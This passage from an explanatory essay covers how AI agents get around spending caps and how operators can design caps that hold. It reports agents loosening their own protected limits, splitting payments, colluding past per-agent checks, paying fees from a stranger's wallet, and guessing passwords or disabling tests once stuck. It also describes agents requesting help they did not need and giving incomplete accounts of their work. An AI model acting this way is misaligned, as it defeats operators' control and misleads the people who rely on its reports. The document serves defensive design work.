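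US competition law is hard to apply to these agents' pricing because it punishes agreements to fix prices, and the agents made none. A firm that told its software to maximise profit also has the same purpose as a firm that competes hard. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning gives firms a reason to study their pricing software, but it doesn't settle which prices are illegal when each firm's software sets them independently.

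### Courts, licences and capital

The Knight case applies almost directly to AI agents. Power Peg was software with no motives, and it sent orders endlessly, much like the accounting agent whose loop ran up $50,000 in cloud charges. A cap that blocks further use would stop either one at the limit, whatever caused the fault.

The comparison is weaker where limits rely on the fear of consequences. Knight's trading loss came out of its own capital and was about 38 times the $12 million it paid to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, lists a censure, a cease-and-desist order and the appointment of an independent consultant. A broker can also lose its registration, which it needs to trade for customers. Someone who splits cash deposits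 risks prison. These consequences give people and firms a reason to stay within limits even when nobody is watching.

An AI agent has no capital, licence or liberty to lose. A developer can penalise it in training, but this changes its behaviour only if training includes situations similar enough to the one where it would break the limit. The operator pays for the damage and may face a court, so legal penalties can affect the agent's behaviour only through the operator's decisions about how to build, limit and supervise it. Agents that hold their own cryptocurrency keys, as in Marino and Juels' examples, would weaken even this link.

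The difference matters more when someone evades a limit deliberately. The threat of ruin didn't save Knight, because nobody there had chosen to break the limit. Fear of punishment is more useful against deliberate evasion, such as splitting deposits, but an operator can rely on it less when the evader is an agent. Ratzlaf also had to drive from bank to bank, whereas a program can split a payment into fifty parts in seconds. Limits that work partly because evasion is tedious for people will therefore be weaker against software.

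Purpose is also harder to apply to an agent. The model that paid its fees from a stranger's wallet wrote that the funds were effectively abandoned, and it is unclear whether a court should treat that sentence as a motive, an excuse or merely text that came before the payment. But investigators can rerun an agent from the moment before the act with one fact changed, which no prosecutor could do with Ratzlaf. Fish and colleagues did this with their pricing agents. If an agent makes five payments of $9,000 when a report is due above $10,000, investigators can raise the threshold to $50,000 and see whether it now makes a single payment of $45,000. If it does so in most reruns, they can conclude, without relying on the agent's explanation, that the threshold affected how it paid.

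## How might a capable agent get around a cap, and what would leave it less room?

How hard an agent works to get around a limit should depend on how much more reward it could earn if the limit were looser. The shadow price measures this, and the multiplier λ approximates it in training. It can also be derived directly from V(d), the best expected reward an agent can earn under a cap of d dollars. The shadow price is V′(d), the rate at which that reward grows as the cap rises.

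Suppose V(d) = 10√d. Then

V′(d) = 10 × ½ × 1/√d = 5/√d.

At a cap of $25, one more dollar is worth about 5 ÷ 5 = 1 unit of reward. At $100, it is worth about 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 units, because the agent has already made its most useful purchases. If the effort and risk of a penalty in getting a dollar past the cap are equivalent to losing 0.8 units of reward, the agent gains by evading the $25 cap but not the $100 cap.

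The agent would stop evading once another dollar added only 0.8 to its reward, which happens at total spending of about $39. Under the $25 cap, it would overspend by about $14. Its reward would rise from 50 to 62.5, but evasion would subtract 11.25, leaving a net gain of 1.25. Under a $4 cap, the net gain would be about 14.5. If finding a way around the cap also subtracted a fixed 5, the agent would evade the $4 cap but not the $25 one. An operator can reduce the incentive to evade by raising the cap or making evasion harder, though a higher cap allows more spending without any evasion.

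The shadow price can mislead when a task gives no reward until it is finished. If a job needs $30 and the cap is $25, raising the cap by one dollar gains the agent nothing, but raising it by five gains the whole reward. The model that paid its fees from a stranger's wallet was in a similar position, since it needed only a small fee to finish its task. For such tasks, an operator should consider what the agent could gain by exceeding the cap by any amount, not just by one dollar.

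### Agents that don't do the sums

Language-model agents may not weigh costs this way. Lin and colleagues found that they tend to underestimate what a task will take, so they will also misjudge what a higher cap is worth.

Some agents keep working when more effort cannot help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 102 solvable software repairs, with 80 steps for each, and broke the working environment in various ways, for example by making the source code read-only. In six of the twelve conditions, only outside help could restore progress. In 98.6% of runs under these six conditions, the models saw enough evidence to tell that they were stuck, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs used up the whole budget. In 3.9% of runs, an agent also made an unsafe request, such as guessing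 a password or disabling a test, always after it had seen this evidence.

Other agents loosen their own limits because that is the quickest way to do what the user asked. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studied a system that gives agents a tool for changing their own settings. One request was to make the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. With no safeguard, a GPT-5.6 model widened a protected limit in 25 of 72 trials. Some requests named the change, while others only described a goal. Hossain and Mahmud call this compliance rather than initiative, and the shadow price doesn't explain it. A cap therefore has to prevent helpful agents, as well as scheming ones, from loosening it.

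### Six ways around

The ways around a cap fall into a few groups, and people have used several of them. Ratzlaf divided his cash among banks, and JPMorgan changed how it measured risk by adopting a new model.

| Way around the cap | Design that answers it | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use a resource that the cap doesn't count | Refuse any resource that has no limit of its own | Resources outside the operator's systems |
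| Divide activity among accounts, copies or periods | One total for all copies, kept over both short and long periods | Accounts that nobody has linked to the agent; very slow activity |
| Have someone else act | Charge a helper's spending to the agent that engaged it | Outsiders who act at their own expense |
| Alter the measurement | A meter that the agent can't write to and that sets its own prices | Honest errors in the prices |
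| Get the limit raised | Changes only through a channel that the agent can't use | People who approve a bad request |
| Gain position cheaply within the limit | Limits on what the agent holds; access that expires | Knowledge, trust and influence |

### Limits the agent cannot edit

Telling an agent not to change its limits is weak protection. Hossain and Mahmud tried one instruction that listed the protected settings by name and another that described the forbidden effects. The first stopped every request that named a setting, but the model still widened a limit in 10 of 36 trials where the user only described a goal. The second stopped the requests that described a goal, but 19 of 36 requests that named a setting got through. With both instructions, the model widened a limit in 4 of 36 trials.

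They then added a check to the settings tool to block any change to a protected limit. Two models attempted such a change in 65 of 167 trials, and none of the attempts succeeded. The attempt count shows that the check was tested, since there would also have been no successes if the models had never tried. But the check covered only that tool. An agent with command-line access could rewrite the settings file directly, and the agent was allowed to turn that access on.

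A stronger design puts the limits, the running totals and the payment key in a separate process. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system of this kind. The process reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, so the agent gains nothing by declaring a smaller sum. It refuses automatic approval for any currency without a limit, and it accepts a new limit only if the owner has signed it. These protections fail if the agent can reach the key some other way. The limits apply to each currency separately, so an agent allowed the equivalent of $100 in each of five currencies can spend the equivalent of $500 in total.

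The channel that carries the owner's approval also has to be inaccessible to the agent. In the wallet study by Breckenridge and colleagues, a higher cap needed the owner's approval, but the agents could also use the channel that carried the approval. Hossain and Mahmud's check is stricter. It won't widen a limit even when the owner asks in conversation, because the tool can't distinguish the owner's request from a stranger's message that the agent is reading. To widen the limit, the owner has to edit the file by hand.

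### Fifty buyers and one price alert

A limit that one agent can't change may still fail when there are many agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure, the money it couldn't recover if the purchases went wrong. When a price alert made buying attractive to all the agents at once, every order passed its own check, yet total exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The same checks were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand, exposure reached 48 times the tolerated amount.

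This can happen without anyone planning it, because copies of an agent tend to react alike. In public test records that Mohammadi analysed, one malicious instruction planted in shared material led an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

The remedy is a shared budget that covers every agent and is checked before each purchase. Mohammadi's system charges each order to the budget at 52% of its value, a share that the eventual loss should exceed only one time in 20. The average loss is 25%, so when the budget is full, real exposure is about 48% of the limit (0.25 ÷ 0.52). Exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. Colluding agents could move a full $1.5 million past the individual checks by splitting it into small transfers, but only $459,000 past the shared budget, however small the transfers were.

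A breaker that halted all the agents when observed losses reached the limit worked less well. Total losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the loss figures were immediate, and at 2.2 times when they lagged.

The shared budget works only if it charges transactions accurately. When the colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved about $1 million, and exposure exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Mohammadi proposes that a trusted register assign each transaction its type and charge any it doesn't recognise at the highest matching rate. This stops the agent from choosing its own rate, but the register can still be wrong. When the price alert also made losses harder to recover, raising the average loss from 25% to 75%, exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the recorded total looked safe.

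A cap on total activity also has to specify the period it covers. Mohammadi tested agents that spread their activity over three periods, with the budget resetting between them, and 72% of the activity got through. A single limit across all three periods was either "an outage or a no-op", meaning it either stopped work or had no effect. Using both short-term and long-term caps would catch more, though a patient agent can always stay below the rate the operator allows for ordinary work.

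A total also includes only the use that the operator records. A model provider can enforce a cap on its own service that no customer's agent can bypass, but, as Khan notes, that cap doesn't add up use across several providers.

### Budgets that divide without growing

If an agent hands work to helpers, the operator needs a rule that keeps delegation from creating money. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the budget of the agent that engaged them. A stricter version also counts what the parent itself spends:

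parent's own spending + sum of helpers' budgets ≤ parent's budget.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that, if every agent obeys this rule, the whole group stays within the original budget however many levels of helpers there are. Suppose the first agent has $100. It spends $20 and gives its helpers $50 and $30. The $50 helper spends $10 and gives $20 each to two helpers of its own. If all the agents spend all they have left, the total is 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 20 = $100.

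The simplest way to enforce the rule is to subtract a helper's share from the parent's balance when the parent hands it over. *Concordat*, a software library for controlling agents (Sikaroudi, 2026), does this. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that "gave" a helper −$50 would have had 100 − (−50) = $150 to spend. The two balances still added up to $100, so a check on the total alone would have missed the error. An agent could benefit from such a bug without understanding accounting, just by trying an unusual amount. The next version required every amount to be zero or more, and also fixed a fault that let runs continue after the dollar budget was gone.

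An agent can exceed its share of a budget even when the budget is divided correctly. *Agent Contracts* reports that its system, which checked usage only between actions, stopped a runaway agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000.

### Three payments from a budget of two

The usual solution is to reserve the most an action could cost before it starts, then replace the reservation with the actual cost afterwards. Suppose an agent has $10 and is about to make a call that could cost up to $4. The system sets aside $4, which leaves $6 for other work. If the call costs $1.50, the balance becomes $8.50. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents that can start other agents, charges each use of a resource to the agent that acted and to every agent above it in the chain, so an agent can't hide that use by delegating the work.

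It is less obvious what to do when no bill arrives. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a budget allows two payments and two helpers get one each:

1. Helper B makes its payment.
2. Helper A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The system waits, assumes that A has failed and refunds A's payment to the shared budget.
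4. B uses the refund to make another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The helpers have now made three payments, although every step looked reasonable and neither tried to cheat. An agent that noticed the pattern could also cause timeouts on purpose. Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain payment charged until a trusted gateway confirms what happened. The system never releases the money just because time has passed, and it writes the amount off if nobody can ever find out what happened.

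Agent libOS follows a similar rule and charges the maximum when it can't tell whether an action took place. Zhang adds that an accounting failure after an outside effect cannot undo the effect. For example, a later ledger error doesn't bring back a payment that has left the bank or an email that has reached a customer. The system can only keep the reservation open for someone to resolve, so the check has to come before the action.

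Reserving the most each call could cost leaves money idle. An agent with $10 could pay for five calls that average $2 each, but if each might cost $6, it has to reserve that much and can run only one at a time. Two helpers that lose contact with each other can't safely share the last dollar, because neither can tell whether the other has spent it. Zhu and Wang prove that the operator has to divide the money in advance for both to keep working.

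### Limits on what an agent keeps

All these designs count what goes out, so an operator should also limit what an agent holds.

For money, the rule can be a maximum balance, with any excess moved to the owner's account. If the maximum were $500, the agent that earned $150 a day could never save more than that, however little it spent. This works only for income that arrives in an account the operator controls.

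The operator can limit access by counting open accounts, live keys, running machines and standing permissions. Suppose the agent that opened a $1 account every day may hold only three at once. However long it runs, it has at most four lasting outcomes and its POWER stays at 0.8 or below. It can still do new work by closing one account before it opens another. Expiry dates have a similar effect. If each account closes after a week, an agent that opens one a day holds about seven.

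*Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea to quantities that aren't billed. Its budget limits irreversible effects and how many levels of helpers an agent may create. The system sets these limits at the start, and the agent can't negotiate them. They are cruder than a dollar limit, since a sent email and a deleted archive may each count as one irreversible effect.

A holdings limit also has to cover commitments that remain in force after the agent is stopped. In Wang's system, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, and the system then signs nothing more for it. But the freeze doesn't revoke spending permissions the agent has already granted to others, so somebody has to cancel them one by one. Counting these permissions as holdings from the start would at least leave fewer to cancel.

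### An honest way to stop

An agent has less reason to look for a way around a limit if it can stop there and still do its job acceptably. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool that ended the run and sent a person a report of what was blocking the work, and told the agents when to use it. In the six conditions where only outside help could restore progress, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls made after the evidence was available fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request in that period fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so the improvement seems to have come from explicitly inviting them to ask for help.

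These were broken environments rather than spending caps, but an agent at a hard cap also faces a barrier that only a person can lift. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes an untested hypothesis for why a bare refusal might make things worse. Agents rarely see refusals in training, so a refusal puts them in an unfamiliar situation where they make more mistakes, and each mistake makes the situation less familiar. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with this hypothesis but don't test the mechanism.

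The tool didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help. On a different set of tasks, the share of such runs in which this model made an accepted request for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% when a separate monitor pointed out the evidence to it. The model's success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

Developers could also train agents to stop and report. Lamb and colleagues' score of −1 for overspending already gives an agent a reason to stop, and a positive score for an honest report would strengthen it. Setting that score is tricky. Suppose finishing within budget scores 1, failing scores 0, and getting caught past the limit scores −1. If the agent has a way around the limit that always finishes the task, and a monitor catches it with probability q, evasion scores

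(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

on average. If a report scores 0.3, reporting is better only when q is above 0.35. Raising the score to 0.6 lowers the required detection rate to 0.2, which is easier to achieve. But suppose the agent has enough budget for one more honest attempt and gets no credit for a report afterwards. It will then give up whenever its chance of success is below 0.6, including on many tasks it would probably have finished.

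A trainer could reduce this problem by rewarding a report only when the agent has real evidence that it is stuck. Chen and colleagues' test labels the step at which the agent has this evidence, and they suggest using such labels in training but haven't tried it. Training wouldn't replace the cap, since training with a monitor that misses most evasions would reinforce evasion.

### False alarms and idle agents

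Each of these safeguards blocks some legitimate work. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders in the rush that followed, and later orders had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget would have allowed more of the rush orders but would have exceeded the real limit in up to 33% of runs. A better remedy was to let a person approve a limited number of exceptions and record them separately. With 50 exceptions per period, 93% of the later orders went ahead, and the company took on another $75,000 of approved exposure.

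Human approval also has a limit, because people tire. Wang's target for AESP is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while interrupting no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Suppose a firm's agents request 10,000 payments a day, ten of them unauthorised. A system that just met the target would stop nine unauthorised payments and about 500 legitimate ones. At a minute each, reviewing the legitimate ones would take more than eight hours, and a reviewer who has approved 50 in a row may not look closely at the next. Wang lists this fatigue among the problems AESP doesn't solve, and notes that an attacker could cause it by flooding the owner with requests.

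Agents can also ask for help when they don't need it. In ten runs with Chen and colleagues' tool, the agent asked for help over a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and each time it left the repair undone. Nearly all the reports named the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done, which the person taking over needs to know.

Sikaroudi found a similar drawback in customer service. Concordat withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer had said yes, and simulated customers pressed the agent to skip that step. With one model, an ordinary agent made changes without the customer's approval in 29 of 128 runs, while the restricted agent never did. But the restricted agent completed seven fewer runs overall. In most of the runs that only the ordinary agent completed, the restricted one had passed the customer to a human. Sikaroudi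 then added three sentences telling the agent to explain the rule and ask again. With another model, the restricted agent handed over 7 customers and the ordinary one 11, but because the model had also changed, it is unclear how much the sentences helped.

### Where there is nothing to count

Even a well-built meter can't detect some ways around a cap. If an agent reads a password during permitted work, the log records only one request. The operator can make the password expire sooner or hide it from the agent, but even a limit on accounts won't help until the agent uses the password to open one.

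Work that other parties do is almost as hard to count. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes chains in which a firm's agent buys data from one service and analysis from another, and pays a third to carry out a trade. Each service may rely on others. The firm's ledger shows a few small fees, while the suppliers spend their own money and use their own permissions. The firm can set limits for its suppliers by contract, but it can't enforce a cap on their machines. Wang's system has the same gap when the agents on both sides of a deal collude, because it checks each agent against the rules of that agent's owner.

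An agent that persuades its manager to raise its limit leaves even less to measure, because the request comes through the proper channel with a valid signature and the ledger correctly records later spending as authorised. A second approver or a waiting period gives people more chance to notice a bad argument. Neither helps if the argument convinces both approvers, or if the manager has stopped checking after months of faultless invoices.
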